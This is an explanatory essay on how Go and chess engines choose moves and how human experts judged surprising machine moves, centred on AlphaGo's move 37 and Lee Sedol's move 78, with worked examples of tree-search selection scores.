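# Superhuman game moves that looked like mistakes, and teaching machine-discovered concepts to human experts

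## How do game engines choose moves, and how do people judge them?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Such programs now play both games better than any human. Experts watching them sometimes think a move is an error, as they did with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee. Some of these moves turned out to be good, and others were errors. Researchers have also tried to extract new strategic ideas from a chess program and teach them to grandmasters. Both the moves and the teaching experiments are relevant to how a person can judge an unfamiliar idea when the machine is the stronger player.

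Here, "engine" means any program that plays or analyses a board game, and "evaluator" means a person who must judge whether a machine's move or answer is good.

### The two games

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty intersection next to it. At the end, each side scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The second player also receives compensation, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. The player with the higher total wins, regardless of the margin.

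Go players count lines from the nearest edge. A row of stones on the third line walls off the two lines beneath it, so players see the third line as the place to make territory. Stones on the fourth line hold the edge less firmly but have more influence over the centre. A player who pushes along the fifth line usually lets the opponent build a solid row on the fourth, with three lines of territory underneath, and players are traditionally taught that this gives away too much. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, one line nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are ordinary against stones on the third line, where they land on the fourth, but against a stone on the fourth line a shoulder hit lands on the fifth.

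A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Beginners learn to count material, with a pawn worth one, a knight or bishop about three, a rook five, and a queen nine. By that count, giving up a piece for no visible return is a blunder, though a player who sees further ahead may call the same move a sacrifice.

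### From a position to a move

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 legal moves and 150 moves per game in Go. No computer can search all the continuations. AlphaGo, the program their paper describes, uses one neural network to reduce the number of moves it considers and another to let it stop searching well before the end of the game.

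The policy network gives each legal move a probability, called its prior, before any search. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using about 28 million positions from games by strong players (6 to 9 dan) on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time. A prior of one in a thousand in this network therefore means that roughly one strong player in a thousand would be expected to play the move. It doesn't measure how good the move is. The team also trained a second copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and this copy won more than 80% of its games against the first. But the search worked better with the weaker, human-trained network. The team guessed that this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on one.

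The value network estimates the expected result from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one outcome, so the network memorised the outcomes. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million training positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

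Tree search, here Monte Carlo tree search, uses both networks to improve on their first guess. It repeats a short cycle, one simulation, many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score, then the best-scoring reply, and so on to the edge of the tree explored so far.
2. Add the position found there to the tree, with priors from the policy network for its legal moves.
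3. Evaluate that position with the value network. (AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick, rough playout to the end of the game.)
4. Carry the evaluation back along the path and update the average of every move on it.

The selection score of a move is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average of all evaluations reached through the move so far, P is its prior, n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, N is the number that have gone through any move in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. AlphaGo used c = 5 and KataGo, Wu's program, uses 1.1. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

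The prior can greatly affect how soon the search tries a move. For example, suppose c = 5 and there are two candidate moves. The familiar one has a prior of 0.5 and a Q of 0.1 on AlphaGo's scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), which is a 55% chance of winning. The other move is unexplored, so its Q starts at 0. It gets its first visit after about 65 simulations if its prior is 0.01, but after about 50,000 if its prior is 0.0001. If that visit produces a high evaluation, the move's Q rises and the search returns to it. If the evaluation is low, the move is left with half its former bonus and probably won't be visited again for a long time.

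The search can miss good moves this way. In informal tests, Wu noticed that a promising but unlikely move could get one poor early evaluation and then not be searched again. During training, KataGo therefore mixes random noise into the priors of the current position (a quarter noise, three quarters network) and gives every move it has tried a minimum number of simulations. Wu adds that "the vast majority of the time, noise moves are bad moves". More generally, most moves to which a good policy network gives a low probability are bad.

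When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is usually but not always the one with the highest average value (Q). It goes by visits because a high average over a few simulations may be a fluke.

Chess engines traditionally search in another way, called alpha-beta. The engine assumes that each side will choose its best reply, scores the positions at the end of the lines it examines, and discards branches that cannot change the answer. Modern engines also discard branches that look poor. The Stockfish project says that version 15.1 of its open-source engine considers only about 1.5 moves per turn on average at great depth, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would find sooner. Engine analysis is therefore strong evidence about a move, but not proof.

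### Engines that learned from people and engines that did not

AlphaGo began by learning from human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both of 2017, learned only from games against themselves (self-play). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero starts with random play and knows only the rules. In every training game it searches before each move. Training then adjusts the policy network to match how often the search visited each move, and the value network to match the game's result. A better policy network improves the next search, which gives the policy network a better target. A prior from AlphaZero therefore predicts how much its own search will favor a move, and a low prior no longer means that humans would avoid the move.

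AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, on thousands of Google's specialised chips. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The paper suggests one reason so few were enough: averaging over many evaluations lets the network's errors partly cancel, whereas alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, carries the largest error to the root of the search tree.

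| Engine | Game | Source of its judgement | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Human games, then self-play | Monte Carlo tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Self-play alone | Monte Carlo tree search |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Self-play alone | Monte Carlo tree search |
| KataGo (2019) | Go | Self-play, with some Go-specific inputs | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Self-play | Monte Carlo tree search |
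| Stockfish | Chess | Handcrafted rules at first, now a neural network | Alpha-beta |

DeepMind never released its programs, and players instead use the last three engines, which are all open source. KataGo made such training possible with far less computation. Wu estimates that its main run would take a single graphics processor about 1.4 years, compared with 41 chip-years for AlphaZero's Go run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo's policy network as competitive with top professionals even without any search. Stockfish dropped the last of its handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and its developers measured Stockfish 19, released in 2026, at up to 44 Elo points above its predecessor.

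### What the numbers measure

Go engines report a win probability, which does not measure the margin of victory. An engine that maximises this probability therefore values a half-point win as much as a thirty-point win. When it is ahead, it will give up territory for safety, which looks like a string of small errors to an observer who counts points.

In chess a draw counts as half a win, so the comparable number is an expected score, and very different positions can have the same expected score. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a post by the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a drawn game from an engine championship in which Stockfish showed exactly 0.0 from move 22 onwards. Leela, which predicts wins, draws and losses separately, put the chance of a draw below one half until about move 50 and gave both sides good winning chances.

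Stockfish's figure was in pawns. Chess engines usually give their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, a unit that dates from when evaluation was mostly a count of material. LCZero points out that the scale is uneven, since going from one pawn ahead to two usually decides the game, while going from ten to eleven changes nothing. The scale also drifted between versions. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), which reproduces a note by Stockfish's programmers, records that a 50% chance of winning corresponded to 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 in July 2022. The programmers then fixed the scale so that 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, though a human with the same advantage may do much better or worse.

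Elo ratings measure players instead of positions. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game, with draws counted as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 230 this gives 0.79, matching the AlphaGo paper's figure. (The formula printed there uses e instead of 10, which would give 0.64.) Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of opponents who have played one another under similar conditions. The Stockfish project says it is almost impossible to rate its engine on the human scale, because a human would first need at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

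### How an expert judges a move

Strong players judge a move partly by learned principles, such as not giving away fourth-line territory in Go or a pawn for nothing in chess. They also calculate how the opponent might reply, and they know what strong players usually do in similar positions. AlphaGo's policy network gives an indirect idea of how much that last kind of knowledge can account for, since it matched the human's choice more than half the time without looking ahead.

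Expert judgement of this kind can be very accurate. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts a 1990 checkers game in which the world champion, Marion Tinsley, saw the program Chinook make its tenth move and immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook resigned after move 36, when its search finally showed that it was lost. Its programmer, Jonathan Schaeffer, later worked out that Tinsley had picked the only strategy that could have beaten the program from that point.

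But a move can fail all three tests, of principle, custom and calculation, without being wrong. Principles summarise what has worked in games between people, and they hold only on average. They also change over time and conflict with one another. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in 2015, has quoted an old Chinese saying that beginners play the corners, average players the sides and masters the centre, but he says most modern players do nearly the reverse. Custom is even weaker evidence, because a move's rarity shows only that people don't play it. Calculation comes closest to proof, but a human can follow few lines of play, and in Go the benefit of a stone may not appear until a hundred moves later.

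Every position in these games has a true result, the one that perfect play by both sides would produce. A move is a mistake if it makes that result worse for the player who chose it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Endgame tablebases list the true result for chess positions with only a few pieces left. For other positions, the best available substitute is the evaluation of a strong engine given plenty of time, though evaluations from later engines sometimes replace those from earlier ones.

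### Four grounds for accepting a move

A person who at first rejects a machine's move may later accept it because the machine won. A win is easy to observe, but it is poor evidence about a single move, since the machine may have won in spite of that move.

There is better evidence for a move when the evaluator has played through the plausible replies, alone or with another engine, and found no refutation. Silver and colleagues report a small example from an informal game. Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves with a reply the program had not predicted, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the reply it had predicted.

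People can also be persuaded by the machine's record. By the time AlphaGo played the opponents who came after Fan Hui, it had won many games, including 494 of 495 against other Go programs. Such a record justifies trusting its average move, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether a particular move is one of the rare failures, which one would expect to find among the odd-looking moves.

Lastly, the evaluator may come to understand the move well enough to explain what it achieves and, ideally, to find a similar move in a new position. Only this one of the four makes the evaluator a better player. It is also the easiest to fake unintentionally, because someone who already knows that a move was good can usually construct a reason for it. Finding good moves in unseen positions is therefore better evidence of understanding than fluent commentary.

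Games make these grounds unusually easy to tell apart, because the rules decide who won. Strategists or doctors can disagree for years with no agreed way to settle the matter, but chess players can have engines play out a disputed position a hundred times. Silver and colleagues did roughly this when they ran 100-game matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings. The result of such a match depends on the engines as well as the position, so it isn't conclusive, but neither side of the argument controls it. People who must approve the work of a system more capable than themselves seldom have a comparable test.

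## What happened with AlphaGo's move 37, and how good was it?

Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played the second of their five games in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before and played Black in this one. Each side had two hours of thinking time, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

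### The move and the first reactions

Game records name a point by its column, lettered from the left and skipping I, and its row, numbered from the bottom. At move 36 Lee played Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. The right side was still fairly open. Lee had two stones a little further up and a group in the lower right corner, and AlphaGo had a loose line of stones along the bottom. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a shoulder hit at P10, on the fifth line.

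Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), was giving the English commentary. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. This was a reasonable guess, since people were relaying the moves from the program to the board and to the broadcast. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the days of the match, he thought P7 would have been more normal. AlphaGo played P7 later, at move 69.

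Lee thought for about 15 minutes, an eighth of his main time, and replied at P11. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee jumped to N12, and AlphaGo then switched to the lower left.

DeepMind's own staff were not much better prepared. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a recollection by Marc Lanctot, who watched from the company's London office while his colleague Lucas Baker explained the game to the room. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo. When AlphaGo played the move, he paused, said he wouldn't expect it in a human game, and tried to work out its purpose. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

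Other players apparently thought the move was weak. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player relayed a second-hand report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, probably this one, and put it at the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. Another player replied that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, had made reducing moves as high as the sixth line when building a large centre, and would probably approve. So the idea had some human precedent, at least as part of an unusual style.

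Fan Hui also found the move odd at first, but then he changed his mind. He told a reporter, "It's not a human move," and kept calling it beautiful.

Lee resigned after 211 moves, according to *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the program's games. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that AlphaGo was a few points ahead at the end. By then Lee was in his last overtime period and AlphaGo was in its first.

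### What the figure "1 in 10,000" measures

The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had looked through AlphaGo's files and found a probability of about one in ten thousand for the move. He didn't make clear whose probability it was, and he added that he still didn't really understand the mechanics. After the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, described it more precisely as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind now describes the same figure as the chance of the move "being used". Without the word "human", readers can easily mistake the number for a sign that AlphaGo had low confidence in the move.

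The one-in-ten-thousand figure is the policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human player was to choose P10. The network had learned from the games of strong players, mostly amateurs, on an online Go server. DeepMind's 2016 paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui, and the program had improved by the time it met Lee, but Google's wording only fits a network that predicts human moves. AlphaGo evaluated the move using its value network and search, and that evaluation must have been favourable by the end of the search, since AlphaGo played the move.

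The board had 325 empty points at the time, so a stone placed at random would land on P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate for a strong player was about 30 times lower, as one would expect for a move that players learn to avoid.

However, moves with such a low prior are not as rare as the figure suggests. Suppose that 300 of the 325 legal moves each had a prior of 0.0001. Together they would have a probability of 3%, so by the network's estimate a human would play one of them about once every 33 moves. The true rate is lower, because many moves have much smaller priors, but some should still turn up over a few games. Most are probably mistakes, but a few are not, such as Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for that move.

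It is also hard to know how accurate the figure is. A direct test would require showing the position to tens of thousands of strong players who had never seen the game. The network's 57% success rate on ordinary positions is little evidence that it can distinguish a one-in-ten-thousand chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### How a search can reach such a move

Redmond said the move was "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until the analysis of variations promoted it. The selection formula shows how this can happen. The example below continues the one in the previous section, and its numbers are illustrative except for the prior of 0.0001 and AlphaGo's constant c = 5.

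As before, the familiar move has a prior of 0.5 and an average evaluation (Q) of 0.10, while the untried shoulder hit starts with a Q of 0. Now suppose that the evaluations of the shoulder hit, once they come in, average 0.20, a 60% chance of winning. The two selection scores then develop as follows:

| Simulations so far | Visits to the shoulder hit | Score of the familiar move | Score of the shoulder hit |
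|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 49,500 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 49,501 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| 60,000 | 10,500 | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| 99,001 | 49,501 | 0.116 | 0.200 |

The search doesn't try the shoulder hit in the first 49,500 simulations. The shoulder hit's bonus grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, until its score passes that of the familiar move. The search then tries it once and gets a good evaluation. From then on the prior hardly matters, because the Q of 0.20 is enough to keep the shoulder hit ahead, and every new simulation goes to it. After about 99,000 simulations it has more visits than the familiar move. AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, so it would now play the shoulder hit. If it had run out of time at 90,000 simulations, it would have played the familiar move, even though it had already evaluated the shoulder hit as better.

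How soon the search returns to the shoulder hit depends heavily on the move's first evaluation. If that had been −0.05 instead of 0.20, the search wouldn't have tried the move again until about 380,000 simulations. The familiar move's evaluation also affects the timing. If its Q had been 0.02 instead of 0.10, the search would have first tried the shoulder hit after about 8,700 simulations, because the gap in value between an untried move and the familiar one is smaller when the position is nearly even.

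So AlphaGo could have missed the move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reaches the same conclusion because nothing in the 2016 paper guarantees that the search will try every legal move. The essay attributes the move's high evaluation to the value network, which had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, because the quick playouts used a policy trained on human positions. If those games against itself had never included moves of this kind, the network might not have learned to value them. A second AlphaGo, trained in the same way but with different random choices, might therefore have played something else.

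### What later engines make of the position

Analysis by KataGo, a stronger engine, largely supports move 37, which suggests that AlphaGo did not simply misjudge the position. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a short published analysis, KataGo would first have played one other exchange (a move and its answer) and then the same shoulder hit.

Wu, KataGo's main developer, has since said in an online discussion that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25%, before any search. He adds that the evaluation hardly changes over the move and the two or three that follow, that both players had other moves about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. Another participant, who isn't an expert player, reports that KataGo rates move 37 as very good but not the best, and Lee's P11 as the best answer. This fits AI Sensei's analysis, which puts another exchange before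 P10 and so doesn't have P10 as the first choice at move 37.

An accurate evaluation can only stay level or fall after a player moves, because it already assumes that the player will find the best continuation. It jumps after a good move only if the engine had overlooked that move. The flat evaluation at move 37 is therefore not evidence that the move was nothing special, though people sometimes cite it as such. A better measure of a move's importance is the gap between its evaluation and that of the next-best alternative. The gap is huge when a player finds the only winning move. At move 37, according to Wu, it was close to zero.

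The two priors, 0.0001 for AlphaGo and 0.25 for KataGo, measure different things. AlphaGo's network was predicting human moves, while KataGo's predicts which moves KataGo's own search will favour. The 2,500-fold difference therefore doesn't measure a change in how good the move is or how likely human players are to choose it. KataGo's prior does show that a network can recognise the move as a serious candidate without any search. With a prior of 0.25 in the example above, the shoulder hit would get its first visit after two simulations instead of 49,500. AlphaGo needed a long search mainly to overcome the low prior that its policy network had learned from people.

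There is good reason to trust KataGo on this position in particular, because it was a quiet one. Wu says that Go engines are strongest in quiet positions, where many moves are reasonable and players must choose which small advantages to collect. They are weakest in sharp fights, where one precise sequence decides the result and human professionals can still occasionally calculate better.

Still, the published evidence is limited. AI Sensei gives no figures, and Wu gives only the prior. Neither names the alternatives or says how close they were. But the game record is public and KataGo is free, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

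### Did the move win the game?

DeepMind's leaders have made large claims for the move. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, wrote on the match's tenth anniversary in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that it "proved to be decisive", and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that "ended up winning the game".

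Redmond, Lee, Hassabis and the 8-dan professional An Younggil gave conflicting accounts of the game, but none of them put the turning point at move 37. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo then built up its advantage subtly while Lee played a few slack moves. An called move 37 "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but called Lee's answer "exquisite". He thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame, and the moves he called brilliant were 151, 157 and 159. Lee said that he had never felt ahead. The American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the commentators still couldn't tell who was leading.

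The stone may well have been useful later. The British Go Association's report says that Lee was outclassed in the middle-game play in the centre. In the game record, the central fighting had reached M9 and M10 by move 113, two columns from the black stones at O10 and P10. Those two stones were there because of the shoulder hit, and strong stones near a fight usually help.

But the move was decisive in a stronger sense only if AlphaGo would have been worse off without it. KataGo's analysis suggests that AlphaGo could have played another good move and kept about the same chance of winning. The later fight would then have gone differently, and some other stone would have ended up in the right place. In any won game, some early stones turn out to be well placed, but that doesn't show that the win depended on them.

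The move may also have helped AlphaGo by using up Lee's time and unsettling him, which engines don't measure. Lee spent a large share of his thinking time responding to it, and he ended the game with far less time left than AlphaGo. There's no good way to estimate how much either effect mattered, and a bad move could have had the same effects if it was surprising enough.

### What changed the experts' minds?

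Opinions of the move had shifted within hours. On emeraldemon's thread, a player replied to the report about Gu Li that he and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism. The only new facts he mentioned were that commentators, and Lee himself, hadn't found any real errors in Lee's play. If Lee had played well and still lost, then AlphaGo's odd-looking move was probably not a bad one. This is an argument from the result, but it is better than just pointing to the win because it accounts for the possibility that Lee lost through his own mistakes. It still doesn't show that move 37 itself was good, since any of AlphaGo's 105 other moves in that game could have made up for a slightly inferior one.

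By the next day Redmond was calling the game exquisite and the discovery of the move "really interesting". He knew by then that AlphaGo had won, and he had a programmer's account of how its search had come to consider the move, but that account didn't explain why a stone at P10 was good for Black. A Go player reading a full log of the search would learn that the evaluations were high, but not why.

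Fan's case is harder to judge, because we can't tell from the word "beautiful" what persuaded him. He changed his mind quickly, and he may have seen what the stone did. But he had also lost five games in a row to an earlier version of AlphaGo, so he had more reason than almost anyone to assume that an odd move from the program was good.

AlphaGo's record was becoming more persuasive to everyone else too. It had never beaten a player of Lee's class before the match, and by the end of the second game it had beaten Lee twice. But a winning record doesn't rule out mistakes, and AlphaGo made real errors in the fourth and fifth games.

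Most players accepted the move before they had the strongest evidence for it. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that a careful check of the continuations came in September 2016, when DeepMind released commentaries by Fan on all five games and on three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both Chinese 9-dans, contributed the analysis, and the commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments from during the games. Engines that anyone could run at home arrived later still.

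### Can anyone explain the move in words?

Wu doubts that a useful explanation exists. He was answering someone who didn't play Go and had offered up to $100 for a thorough explanation. The person hoped to be able to look at several similar boards afterwards and say whether such a move would work, and where.

Wu argues that the move involves no difficult tactics. A strong player can easily see the plausible sequences and the shapes each would leave on the board, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else in the position. Neither people nor engines can calculate that far, so the player must rely on a general sense of which positions are better. Wu thinks that professionals who now judge such moves differently have mostly changed that sense through practice and feedback, and that a verbal explanation would probably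 satisfy people's curiosity without telling them much.

People did offer reasons for move 37, at least one of them on the day of the game. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) starts its explanation with move 15, a stone at Q5 that threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart. Players usually make such a threat much later, and never without first extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added the extension at move 29, and Kierulf says the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the whole arrangement work. Black ended up with about ten points of territory there.

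This explanation refers to particular stones, so a reader can check it against the game record. But it doesn't explain why P10 was better than a more ordinary move in the same area, such as the P7 that Redmond had in mind. It also relies on the ten points that Black eventually got, which nobody could have counted at move 37.

The traditional objection, that a fifth-line move gives away the territory beneath it, is easier to answer in words. Instead of pushing along the fourth line to collect that territory, Lee pushed towards the centre at P11, and at move 63 AlphaGo took Q10, where a push along the fourth line would have begun. If P11 was White's best reply, as the KataGo analysis in the online discussion suggests, the usual warning didn't apply to this position. A club player could follow that explanation, and it shows why the move wasn't bad, which was what had puzzled the commentators.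 If several other moves were equally good, there may be nothing further to explain about why this one was best.

Fan's commentaries are a larger test of Wu's claim, because Fan tried to explain AlphaGo's play to ordinary readers move by move. *Challenge Match* gives reasons for the moves of the fifth game, along with variations and AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comes to a move in a self-play game so strange that he assures readers it is not a misprint, then promises to explain it. He clearly believed he could say something helpful about such moves.

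But these commentaries may persuade readers in large part through the variations and the win rates. When Fan asked Gu and Zhou about an unusual early exchange in the same self-play game, they told him that it "does not lose anything". These two very strong players had looked for a way to punish the exchange and hadn't found one, which is useful to know but isn't a reason to play it. A reader convinced by such a commentary that AlphaGo's move was good would have trouble saying whether Fan's reasons, the lack of a refutation, or AlphaGo's win rate had convinced them.

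An amateur player in the same discussion as Wu was more dismissive, calling all explanations of AlphaGo's moves after-the-fact stories that the next engine would invalidate. In this case, the evaluation from KataGo, a later engine, supports the move. That doesn't show that anyone's explanation was correct, since the move could be good for reasons nobody has mentioned.

Wu's claim is most convincing as a claim about choosing the move in a new position. None of these explanations includes a way to judge when a fifth-line shoulder hit is good and when it merely gives away territory. One could test whether words can teach this by giving players unfamiliar positions, some where the move works and some where it doesn't, and comparing those who had read an explanation with those who had only practised against an engine. Fan's commentaries didn't include such a test.

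Players do seem to have learned a more modest lesson, that a move like the fifth-line shoulder hit is worth considering. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, wrote that players of all levels had begun to try new moves of their own and to question inherited advice, and Silver says that the shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge. One well-known example is enough to teach this lesson, but Wu thinks players have to learn by playing how to judge whether such a move works in a given position.

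## Which other strange machine moves were right, and which were real mistakes?

Move 37 is famous partly because it turned out well. Other odd machine moves turned out badly, and commentators couldn't always tell the difference at the time. We have to look at both kinds to know how much weight to give an expert's surprise.

### Odd-looking moves that were good

Silver and colleagues printed ten of AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish in their 2017 paper, and in several of them AlphaZero gives up material for a return that comes much later. In one game AlphaZero, playing White, had an unprotected knight on h6, next to Stockfish's king. At move 19 it moved a rook to e1 instead of saving the knight, and the king took the knight. AlphaZero was now a knight and a pawn down, and by the beginner's count it stayed behind until move 39. Meanwhile, Stockfish's king stood in the open, and at move 35 one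 of its rooks and one of its knights were still on their starting squares.

Grandmasters mostly admired these games, but they already knew the results when they judged the rook move, whereas Redmond had to judge move 37 without knowing how the game would end. DeepMind also chose which games to publish, and a list of wins leaves out sacrifices that failed. Critics also objected that Stockfish had to spend a fixed minute on each move, when chess engines normally manage their own time. In 2018 DeepMind reported a longer match with ordinary time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. A generally unsound style could hardly have produced that score, though this particular sacrifice might still fail against perfect defence.

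A strange habit is easier to test in poker than in chess, where a particular sacrifice happens once. Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus, a program that beat champion players in 2017 with the help of "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players didn't use in that way at the time. The same kind of bet recurs over thousands of hands, so the winnings are some evidence of whether the habit works.

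Kasparov's second game against Deep Blue in 1997 contains moves that looked too good for a machine. Chess programs of the time tended to take material when they could, so Kasparov used weak pawns as bait. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) analyzes the position before White's 36th move. Deep Blue could have won two pawns by moving its queen to b6, but according to notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, Black would then have pushed a pawn to e4 and got considerable counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop on e4, blocking that push. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused the IBM team of getting help from a grandmaster.

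Anyone can now check whether a machine could have found these moves. Albert Silver reports that three later engines (Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8) all choose the same pawn exchange. Komodo also gives White about as large an advantage if the queen goes to b6 before the bishop goes to e4. The admired move, like move 37, was therefore good but not the only good option.

Deep Blue's log suggests that it chose the bishop move, which people took for human judgement, because a deeper search showed that the pawn was worth less than it had seemed. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Robert Hyatt reproduces the log entry for move 37. At search depths of nine and ten, the queen move scored highest, at 53 and 55. At depth eleven, after about three minutes, its score dropped to 32 and the bishop move overtook it with 37. Hyatt's own chess program, Crafty, made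 the same switch in about half a minute on newer hardware. Some of Kasparov's supporters reply that IBM could have edited the log, but that wouldn't explain why unrelated engines find the moves too.

AlphaGo played loose endgame moves because it was maximising its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would give up points for safety when it was ahead. Its move 167 in the second game against Lee looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give him a fighting chance. An Younggil suggested that players should perhaps read such a move as a declaration of victory.

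That explanation doesn't cover every slack move. It applies only when the engine is ahead and giving up points makes its position safer. If the engine is behind, giving up points for nothing makes no sense under either goal.

### Move 78 and AlphaGo's collapse

AlphaGo did that in the fourth game. Lee, playing White, had taken territory in the corners and along the edges while AlphaGo built up the centre, and commentators had begun to think he was losing. With move 78, at L11, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. Gu Li called it a divine move and admitted he hadn't foreseen it. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), Google's running report on the match, quotes Redmond's view that the move was "really brilliant" and enabled Lee to win.

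AlphaGo replied at K10 and estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had got confused on move 87. According to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, he then corrected himself, saying that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo only detected it around move 87. So AlphaGo played about three more moves before its evaluation reflected the mistake.

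AlphaGo probably overlooked the wedge for the same reason it nearly overlooked move 37, which is that its policy network gave the move a very low probability. The search uses that network to predict the opponent's replies as well as to suggest AlphaGo's own moves. Google put the probability of move 78 at one in ten thousand, which would have kept the wedge out of the search for a long time. Commentators suspected something like this on the day. This explanation fits the delay, although DeepMind's public figures don't show how many simulations the wedge received before Lee played it.

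Move 78 almost certainly did not force a win. If move 79 was a mistake, AlphaGo had a better reply, and the wedge alone didn't win the game. Lee took a similar view when he retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that he had won because of a bug in how AlphaGo responded to a tricky move. Players who have re-examined the position with stronger engines generally agree that Black can defend.

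But move 78 wasn't an error, even if perfect play would have refuted it. If Lee was already losing, no move could have worsened his result under perfect play, so his best choice was the move AlphaGo was least likely to answer correctly. The wedge was an excellent choice on that basis, and Redmond was right that it enabled Lee to win.

AlphaGo's own moves from 87 onwards are harder to defend. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, picks out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily answer. After he did, AlphaGo had lost points or future opportunities. Kierulf thinks that AlphaGo could find the correct answers to its threats but still chose moves that worked only if Lee missed them, because its tree search averages over replies.

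A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose AlphaGo has a 20% chance of winning. It considers a threat that reduces this to 18% if the opponent answers, but raises it to 95% if the opponent ignores the threat. A competent opponent always answers, so the threat is really worth 18%. But if 5% of the simulations follow replies that ignore it, the average is

0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 95% ≈ 22%

and the bad threat looks better than a quiet move. It looks better whenever more than 2.6% of the simulations follow bad replies.

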